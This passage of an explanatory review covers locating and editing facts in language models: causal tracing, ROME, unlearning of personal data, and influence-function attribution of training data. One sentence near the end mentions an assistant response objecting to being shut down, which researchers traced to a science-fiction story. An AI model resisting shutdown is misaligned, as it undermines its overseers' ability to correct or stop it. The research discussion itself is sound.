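In the clean run, the researchers save all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses most of the information about which building the sentence describes. In the last run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activation $h$ at one token and one layer, then let the later layers run as usual. The tracing effect is the probability that this recovers:

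$$P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 of those points. The largest recovery was in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, where most of the effect came from the MLP layers. They proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the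 end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact.

### How ROME writes a new fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The last step of an MLP layer multiplies a pattern of neuron activity, $k$, by a matrix of weights, $W$. ROME treats this matrix as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and the output $Wk$ is a value containing facts about it.

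To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs its key. It runs the name through the model after a number of short random texts and averages the neuron activity at the last token of the name, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". So far no weight has changed. The last step replaces $W$ with

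$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the layer now produces the new value for the Space Needle. For any other key $k$, the output moves by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is meant to be small for other subjects. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

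Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of edits, and in 96.4% of cases with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, the old answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more likely in every edit, but similar subjects kept the old answer only 40.4% of the time.

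On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had shown the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues pointed out that agreement between averages doesn't show that tracing works for individual facts. They studied 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, a choice based on average tracing results. But for many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If edits worked best where tracing located a fact, edits at layer 6 should have worked less well for those facts.

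For each fact, the researchers restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p},$$

which is 1 when the edit makes the false answer certain.

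At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others, and with scores this high, little variation was left for tracing to explain. On rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. That gain of 2.4 points is larger than the earlier 0.1, but still far too small to help an engineer choose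 a layer.

The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing was also no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Four altered editing problems

Because tracing is meant to recover a true answer, while these edits insert a false one, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one or five layers. The table uses their example prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain.

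| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone (ROME) | Most that tracing added with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" likely | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
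| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the subject is noisy | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, the only problem that uses the same noisy input as tracing, but the gain was only 3.2 points with fine-tuning of five layers and 0.3 with ROME. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since an engineer wants the right answer to a normal prompt. For every problem, always editing a good layer for the model worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

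### Why tracing and editing disagree

Unlike the failures involving SHAP scores or probes, this one does not come from mistaking a correlation for a cause, because tracing is itself an intervention. Tracing correctly measures what happens when noise is added to the subject and one activation is restored to its normal value. But an editor needs to know where a new signal would have an effect when the subject is intact and the signal must override the "Seattle" answer the model is about to give.

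A simplified example shows how an edit can work outside the layer that tracing identifies. Suppose three layers add 1, 6 and 1 points to the score for "Seattle", and "Paris" has no points. Tracing would single out the middle layer. But the residual stream sums what the layers write, so adding 10 points for "Paris" at any of the three makes it win 10 to 8, without removing the 6 points. ROME searches for an output that changes the answer, so it will tend to find one that is strong enough.

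Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They propose that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. An edit in one layer can then override information that the model gathers in others. They admit that this leaves a puzzle, because changing the order of a model's layers badly damages it, so where information enters ought to matter. The conjecture by Meng and colleagues about middle layers doesn't fully solve the puzzle either, since edits also worked at layers 1 and 25.

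Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer another explanation, in which an edit opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons and later layers receive only the second one's output. Their activations are (1, 0) on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) on a prompt about the Colosseum. Only the first neuron distinguishes the landmarks, and it has no effect on the answer. The second could change the answer but is inactive on both prompts.

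Now a researcher copies the Eiffel Tower's activation into the Colosseum prompt, but only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds (1, 1), giving (0, 1), so the second neuron switches on and the answer becomes "Paris". That neuron was off on both original prompts, but the changed answer makes it look as though the diagonal direction stored the city. Makelov and colleagues show that a change along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never held the fact. The two explanations are compatible, and neither predicts which layer will be best to edit.

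Tracing may also be too unstable to locate individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. A result that can shift by eight layers with rewording is little help in choosing where to edit. However, this evidence covers only a handful of prompts, and it doesn't explain why edits worked almost everywhere.

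Average tracing results can still show where edits to a model tend to work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them with the success of edits across layers in two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger average tracing effects. An engineer has to try some edits to find out whether average tracing results are a good guide for a particular model.

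### Successful edits as evidence of location

Researchers also take a successful edit as evidence that they found where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference with truthfulness instead of a single fact. They started from an existing method that trains a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose probes best recognise truthful answers, and adds to each a direction that separates truthful from untruthful answers.

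Wang and Veitch found that these 16 heads worked far better than random sets of 16. But this comparison tested the heads and the quality of their edits together. The direction for each head came from the same activations as its probe, so a head with a poor probe also tended to get a poor direction.

They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads made the model about as truthful as training all the heads together, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, 5 matched the full training, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

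A successful edit shows that changing this place is enough to change the behaviour. To show that the place is special, researchers have to compare it with other places, using the best edit for each. ROME scored above 96% in nearly every tested layer of GPT-J, which suggests that a particular fact has many effective locations, as truthfulness does, even though truthfulness is a broader behaviour. Meng and colleagues had better evidence that the middle layers are special, because edits there did best, on average, on tests with rephrased prompts and similar subjects.

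### When the edited model writes freely

Most of these scores come from a narrow test, in which the model completes the edited sentence or something close to it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on ordinary questions. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, one at a time, and had it respond in free text. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The average was low partly because two methods did much worse than ROME, which reached 58.5%, and MEMIT, which reached 55.2%.

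Much of the drop came from removing help that earlier tests had given the models. Those tests supplied the correct preceding words as the model predicted each word of an answer, and cut the answer off at the correct length. In one experiment with ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model decide when to stop lowered success from 78.3% to 55.6%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model correctly wrote "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

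*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models on negated prompts. After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of negated ones.

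They conclude that edits mostly link a name to a word, regardless of the rest of the sentence. This doesn't hold for all of their data. On another dataset, the same figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so "not" had a large effect. Unedited models may also be little affected by "not", so a fair comparison would include how they treat facts they already have. The true-or-false test is stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT produced the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time, but the edited model labelled the same statement true in only 37.3% of cases.

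### Facts that follow from the edited one

If customers have 30 days to return an item, someone who bought a kettle 20 days ago can still return it. The engineer needs his edit to change this answer too. Researchers test such consequences with two-hop questions. For instance, after changing a woman's stored citizenship to Japanese, they ask the model who her country's head of state is. The model already contains the fact of who Japan's head of state is and only has to combine it with the new one.

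In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on new facts. The models repeated the facts 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. When the questions used facts the models already had, they got just over half right. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and they would probably do better if they could first write down the intermediate fact, such as a person's country.

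Shi traces the failure to the place where the model combines the facts. To look up the head of state, the model starts using its representation of "her country" well before the final layers. Fine-tuning made the model output "Japan" at the end, but in most cases the earlier representation still looked more like the old country. The model could still look up the head of state, but it was using the wrong country. When Shi replaced only the earlier representation in Qwen2.5-7B with the original model's representation of the new answer, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

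Training the model to form the right representation worked even better. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 71%, compared with 54% for facts the model already had.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a similar problem in ROME, where the new fact sometimes appears too late for later layers to use it. Writing the fact into several layers raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 points, or 96%, which means it rose from about 16% to only 32%. The choice of layer can therefore matter a lot for facts implied by the edit, even when nearly every layer works for the edited sentence.

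### After thousands of edits

A company's policies change often, so the engineer may need to make many edits to the same model. In the sequential test by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits, and ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%. The edits also damaged facts that nobody had edited.

Newer methods have largely solved the most severe part of this problem, the loss of general ability after thousands of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) shows that models edited with four earlier methods lost nearly all their general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while a method that limits the size of the changes preserved most of it through 20,877. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports stable general ability after 10,000 edits with another approach. According to *Spectral Characterization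 and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), repeated edits cause this loss by distorting the directions in the weight matrices that matter most for general ability.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several stable editing methods normalise each update, and that performance collapses immediately when this step is removed. But a model can keep its general ability and still get the consequences of an edited fact wrong, so these results don't replace two-hop tests.

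### How editors choose layers now

Many researchers use the default layers in EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods. Liu and colleagues did this, and *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, notes that using the defaults makes tracing unnecessary. Others still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) describes an editor that picks, for each model, the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect. *HiEdit* (2026) instead learns to select different layers for different facts.

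Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) argue in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that one fixed layer per model is usually enough, and that editors can find it by trying edits on a small sample of facts. On most of their datasets, the best fixed layer came close to the best layer for each individual fact. A dataset of biographies was the hardest case. In GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded 89.0% of the time at the best layer for each fact, 82.6% at the best fixed layer, and 68.9% at the layer chosen by tracing. The 89.0% is an upper limit because it uses whichever layer turned out best after the edit.

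Trying every layer takes a lot of computing, so they also developed an estimate that requires no edits. For each layer $L$, it adds up

$$\sum_i g_L(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot g_L(\text{new answer}_i),$$

where $g_L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights and $i$ runs over the sample facts. The layer with the highest total is the one to edit. This was about 30 to 60 times faster than trial edits. In GPT-2 XL, its layers beat those chosen by tracing by about 2% on average on a combined score. Tracing, in turn, did better than picking layers at random, so it is a usable guide to a model's layers but a weak one.

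These comparisons mostly measure whether a model repeats the new fact, although the combined score includes some questions about its consequences. Shi chooses a layer with those consequences in mind. On questions outside the test set, Shi blocks attention to the intermediate answer from a given layer onwards and finds the earliest layer at which the model keeps at least 90% of its correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is layer 24 of 28. The model has finished reading the intermediate fact by then, so training aims to have the new fact in place at that layer. This method also locates something by intervention, but it measures where the model uses a fact, which an editor needs to know if the change is to affect other answers.

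## Erasing personal data from selected weights

Suppose a customer finds that a company's model can recite her email address, which was in old support messages used for training. She asks the company to delete it. Editing the fact would only give the model a wrong address for her. The surest solution is to remove her messages and train the model again, but Wu and Zhou point out in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) that this becomes less practical as training costs rise.

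Unlearning is the cheaper alternative. It changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces specified information, ideally leaving it as if the data had never been there. The engineer needs a forget set (her details) and a retain set (answers the model should keep). A simple method called gradient difference then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \gamma L_{\text{forget}},$$

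where each $L$ is the model's loss on that set, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ determine how much each set counts. Raising the loss on one email address can easily damage other answers. Localized unlearning tries to limit the damage by first finding the weights responsible for the information and then changing only those.

### Checking one attribution against another

*DEPN* (2023), an early method for erasing personal data, uses attribution to score neurons and sets the top-scoring "privacy neurons" to zero. According to the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), this reduced the risk of leaks from BERT, a small model, by almost 40%. Erasing more data meant zeroing more neurons, which significantly harmed the model's performance.

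A drop in leaks doesn't show that those neurons stored the data. To check that, researchers need to know where the data actually are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain why checking against a second attribution method is circular. The two methods could choose the same weights and both be wrong.

One way to test whether attribution methods can find the weights that hold a piece of information is to choose the weights first and then write the information into them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They also tested the methods on passages that models had already memorised. The neurons that the methods picked for one passage tended to matter for other passages too, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024).

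### Unlearning in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding the right weights helps with unlearning. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. They selected weights in units called value vectors, each containing the weights through which one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream.

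They first took three existing attribution methods and let unlearning change only the 10% of value vectors that each method ranked highest. For comparison, they did the same with a random 10%. A method that forgets more usually also does more damage, so they compared the whole trade-off instead of a single result. If $\theta_o$ is the original model's weights and $\theta$ the weights after unlearning, they tested the blends

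$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each blend they measured how much of an answer the model could complete from the shortest sufficient beginning. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer scores about 0.8. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off.

On Llama, random vectors scored 0.529 and the attribution methods between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo 2, random vectors scored 0.582 and the attribution methods between 0.508 and 0.542. Random selection also did better on a second measure, the quality of forgetting once the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness. In two follow-up tests with different settings, one attribution method had a slightly larger area than random selection but did worse on the second measure both times.

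To rule out the possibility that the attribution methods had just picked the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the retain set only, chose 10% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from the forget set therefore had to be in those vectors. They then ran unlearning on those vectors and, separately, on a different random 10%.

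Knowing the right vectors made no clear difference. In 16 comparisons across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the right vectors did better than the wrong ones in 9 and worse in 7, and the smallest p-value was 0.31.

### Suppression and erasure

Unlearning can suppress information by changing weights that don't hold it. Suppose the model's score for the customer's address is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights. Training on her messages raised $a$ from 0 to 5 and left $b$ at 0. Setting $a$ back to 0 erases what training added. Setting $b$ to −5 gives the same score but only suppresses the address, because $a$ is still 5. If later training moves $b$ back towards 0, the address returns.

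Both measures used by Lee and colleagues depend on the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish suppression from erasure. When the researchers changed the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned the facts stayed unchanged. Their experiment is good evidence that an engineer can suppress a fact from many places in a model, but it doesn't show whether the location matters for erasing it.

There is also evidence that ordinary unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge without removing it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined vectors in the weights that are associated with particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, whereas directly ablating them removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract. The customer might not mind suppression if she only cares what the company's chatbot says, but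 it's a poor guarantee if the company publishes the weights and other people can train the model further.

### Personal records in known weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA, a set of models built to test whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the data. They created 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions from the open OLMo models. They divided 1,200 synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the network's last two layers.

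When the training text concerned someone in a group, the researchers updated only that group's weights. They updated all the weights on ordinary text, which they mixed in to preserve the model's general abilities. They had also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but then neither model memorised enough.

Three groups formed the forget set, so its data occupied 15% of the eligible weights. The other three formed the retain set. For each of four types of data (email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers), the researchers selected 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The model could reproduce all 200 people's details of that type.

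To measure precision, they gave every weight a score $s$ for how much unlearning had changed it, or for how far unlearning had reversed the change from the earlier training. The precision is then

$$P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}),$$

the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' 15% scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. Chance is 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported whichever gave a method its best result.

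The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits layers selected from earlier causal tracing research and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex selects parts of the model where the gradients for the forget and retain sets point in different directions. SimNPO trains the whole model against the answers it should forget, without selecting a location. For comparison, the researchers built OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights that actually hold the forget set.

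The table shows the results of using each method to remove email addresses. "Forget" is the percentage of tokens in those addresses that the model still predicted correctly, so lower is better. "Retain" is the same percentage for details of a different type that the model should keep, so higher is better. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Precision | Forget | Retain | Change in MMLU |
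|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

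Precision was almost the same for the other types of data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never scored above 0.501, and SimNPO never above 0.516. OracleGrad's precision was high only because it couldn't change any other weights.

OracleGrad had the best overall results, but a method could forget well without being precise. On the 7B model, MemFlex forgot about as much as OracleGrad for every type of data. SimNPO forgot phone numbers better than OracleGrad, leaving 1.1% of tokens correct compared with 11.0%. But both methods did damage elsewhere. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points. After MemFlex removed the email addresses, the 7B model still ranked each token of the details it was meant to keep as the most likely, but it gave the complete answers a probability close to zero.

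Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the supposedly erased data. They recovered some of the email addresses after erasing them with each of the three existing methods, and the fewest after erasing them with OracleGrad. Phone and licence numbers were as hard to recover after SimNPO as after OracleGrad.

### Why the existing methods scored at chance

LACUNA's random masks make precision very hard to achieve because they spread the target weights so evenly that nearly every layer contains the same share. A method that selects whole layers therefore can't score above 0.5 by choosing better layers.

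Gradients don't help much within a layer either. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects neuron $j$ to output $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Nothing in this formula depends on whether earlier training stored data in that particular weight. If two weights have the same $\delta_i x_j$, they get the same gradient, even if one belongs to the forget groups and the other doesn't.

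We should therefore expect these methods to score near 0.5. They might do better if the data were in whole neurons or attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues tried such masks in early tests and found that the models memorised about as much, but chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture.

### What the true location contributed

OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in being given the data's location in the weights. The researchers don't report a matched random control, here gradient difference restricted to a random 15% of the weights, which they would need to separate the effects of these two differences. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control and found no benefit from the true location, but they looked only at outputs. Combining their control with LACUNA's recovery test would show whether changing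 the right weights makes erasure last.

LACUNA also makes OracleGrad's task easier than a real deletion request. The forget and retain sets occupy separate weights, so OracleGrad can't directly change the weights assigned to people whose data it should retain. The two sets contain different types of data, such as licence numbers to forget and email addresses to retain, because some methods did badly when both sets had the same type. The company, by contrast, has to delete one customer's email address and keep everyone else's.

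Even a correct location may not indicate the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic facts into known parts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could identify where a fact was stored with an AUROC of 0.981, but the storage location matched the better place for unlearning in only 17 of 36 cases. The match rate was this low because training LoRA's small additions worked better than changing the original weights in 35 of the 36 cases. Knowing where a fact was stored therefore did little to help choose between them.

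Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by what the planned update would do if it changed only that group. They estimate its effects from gradients and give group $g$ the score

$$\frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}.$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to retained answers and other protected behaviour, and $e_N$ is the predicted effect on neutral text. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An engineer would therefore choose weights where he expects the update to have the desired effect, whether or not those weights hold the data.

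They combined this score with a check, partway through unlearning, that could replace some of the chosen weights. On LACUNA's 7B model, the combination beat the selected alternatives in all six comparisons that used SimNPO or a related objective. With gradient difference, it lost to some older methods. In a separate test based on the fictitious authors, it only narrowly beat random selection, which beat seven of the nine other methods under both objectives tested.

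### How models store facts naturally

LACUNA's models probably don't resemble ordinary ones. In normal training, every example can change every weight, and nothing keeps one person's details apart from another's. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memorised data may not be very localised in ordinary models. They checked whether masked training left an obvious mark on the weights, and a classifier could barely detect one. But weights can look normal even if the data in them are arranged unnaturally.

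The amount of training was also unusual. The personal records and the questions about them came to 3.4 billion tokens, nearly 3 million per person, whereas a real customer's address might appear in just a few messages. Lee and colleagues have the same doubt about their own experiment, in which they also forced the model to store facts in chosen weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by studying facts that three models had learned in ordinary training, such as which sport an athlete plays. They distinguished between the MLP layers that look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name and the later components that turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

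The researchers then fine-tuned only the lookup layers to make the model name a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When they changed the question to multiple choice, the model gave the new answer far more reliably than it did after they fine-tuned weights chosen in other ways, including by causal tracing. Further training recovered about 20% of the original answers, compared with up to 63% for weights chosen by causal tracing. Fine-tuning random sets of MLP layers also worked less well than fine-tuning the lookup layers.

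Guo and colleagues think causal tracing tends to pick the later components. Changing those components blocks one way of getting the answer out, but leaves the sport in the residual stream. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers also used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and recovery tests don't have that problem.

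This is the best evidence here that location can matter for naturally learned facts. Guo and colleagues present it as a reply to Hase and colleagues' finding about fact edits. However, the athletes played only three sports, and many athletes share the same lookup layers, whereas an email address belongs to one person. When the researchers changed every athlete in a sport to golf, most ways of choosing weights worked about equally well.

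A location can also become outdated while the engineer is changing the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components two models used for various tasks during fine-tuning. The attention components changed substantially but the MLP components were more stable, so outdated locations may be less of a problem for stored facts than for skills.

### Entangled knowledge

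Even if the engineer finds the right weights, those weights may also do other things. Researchers call knowledge entangled when different subjects share structure inside a network. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested in September whether entanglement makes unlearning more harmful. They trained six small models (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia and varied how far biology was separated from everything else.

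To separate biology from other subjects, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. During part of training, biology articles could update only this subnetwork. Across the six models, that part ranged from none of training to all of it. The longer the restriction lasted, the further apart a model's activations for biology and other subjects became.

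The researchers then made every model forget biology with three unlearning methods, none of which used information about the subnetwork. They compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With the third, it was only 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped.

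Confining biology to a few weights changes both where it is stored and how much it overlaps with other subjects, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of localization and entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, separation helped methods that weren't given the location, which suggests that a developer can make later unlearning easier without solving the problem of attribution. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine what the model memorises to specific weights from the start.

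## Removing training examples blamed for a harmful behaviour

An engineer who can't find a behaviour in the weights can look for the training examples that caused it, remove them and train the model again. Because retraining can change any weight, the engineer has to decide which examples to remove but not where in the model to intervene. Testing each choice of examples takes another training run. Training data attribution is an attempt to predict the results of those runs.

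### What retraining would change

Let $D$ be the training set, with $N$ examples, and $S$ the examples the engineer might remove. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights after training on all of $D$, $\hat\theta_{D \setminus S}$ for the weights after training without $S$, and $f$ for a measure of the harmful behaviour. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the effect of removing $S$ as

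$$I(S) = f(\hat\theta_{D \setminus S}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

A negative value means that removing the examples reduces the behaviour. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a careful comparison averages several runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate checks of predictions about single examples require hundreds of retrained models.

Influence functions estimate the effect without any retraining. Each example contributes $1/N$ of the average training loss, and the method asks how the trained weights would shift if that contribution became slightly smaller. Extending this small shift to full removal gives

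$$I(S) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points towards weights that fit example $i$ less well, and removing the example tends to move the model's weights that way. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the data constrain that movement. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. Finally, $\nabla f$ converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour.

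Suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 by minimising half the squared distance to each number. It learns 2. The gradient for the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8 and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the weight by −8/5 = −1.6. The average of the remaining numbers is 0, so the true shift is −2. In this model, the percentage by which the estimate is too small always equals the percentage of the data removed. The error is negligible when one example in a million is removed, but it is 20% here because one of the five examples is removed.

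*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a single best set of weights, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks have many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so $H$ may have no inverse. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible.

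*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the repaired formula estimates what would happen if someone gave an example less weight while penalising the model for changing its other outputs or moving far from its current weights. Retraining from scratch imposes no such penalties, so the formula doesn't estimate its result. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks and expect the method to miss major reorganisations during training.

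Grosse and colleagues still found the scores informative when they applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. For one response, in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential passage for the largest model came from a science fiction story about a lonely ship's computer. But the influence on a typical answer was spread over many passages, so deleting the few with the highest scores would probably change little.

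### Two copies of a bad example

Suppose the training data contain two copies of a message with wrong refund advice, and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero, but removing both ends the wrong advice. The individual effects therefore don't add up to the joint effect. The same is true of two redundant components inside a model.

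In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) duplicated every training point for a simple classifier. Removing any single point then had no effect, but most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero. These values therefore didn't predict the effect of removing a single copy.

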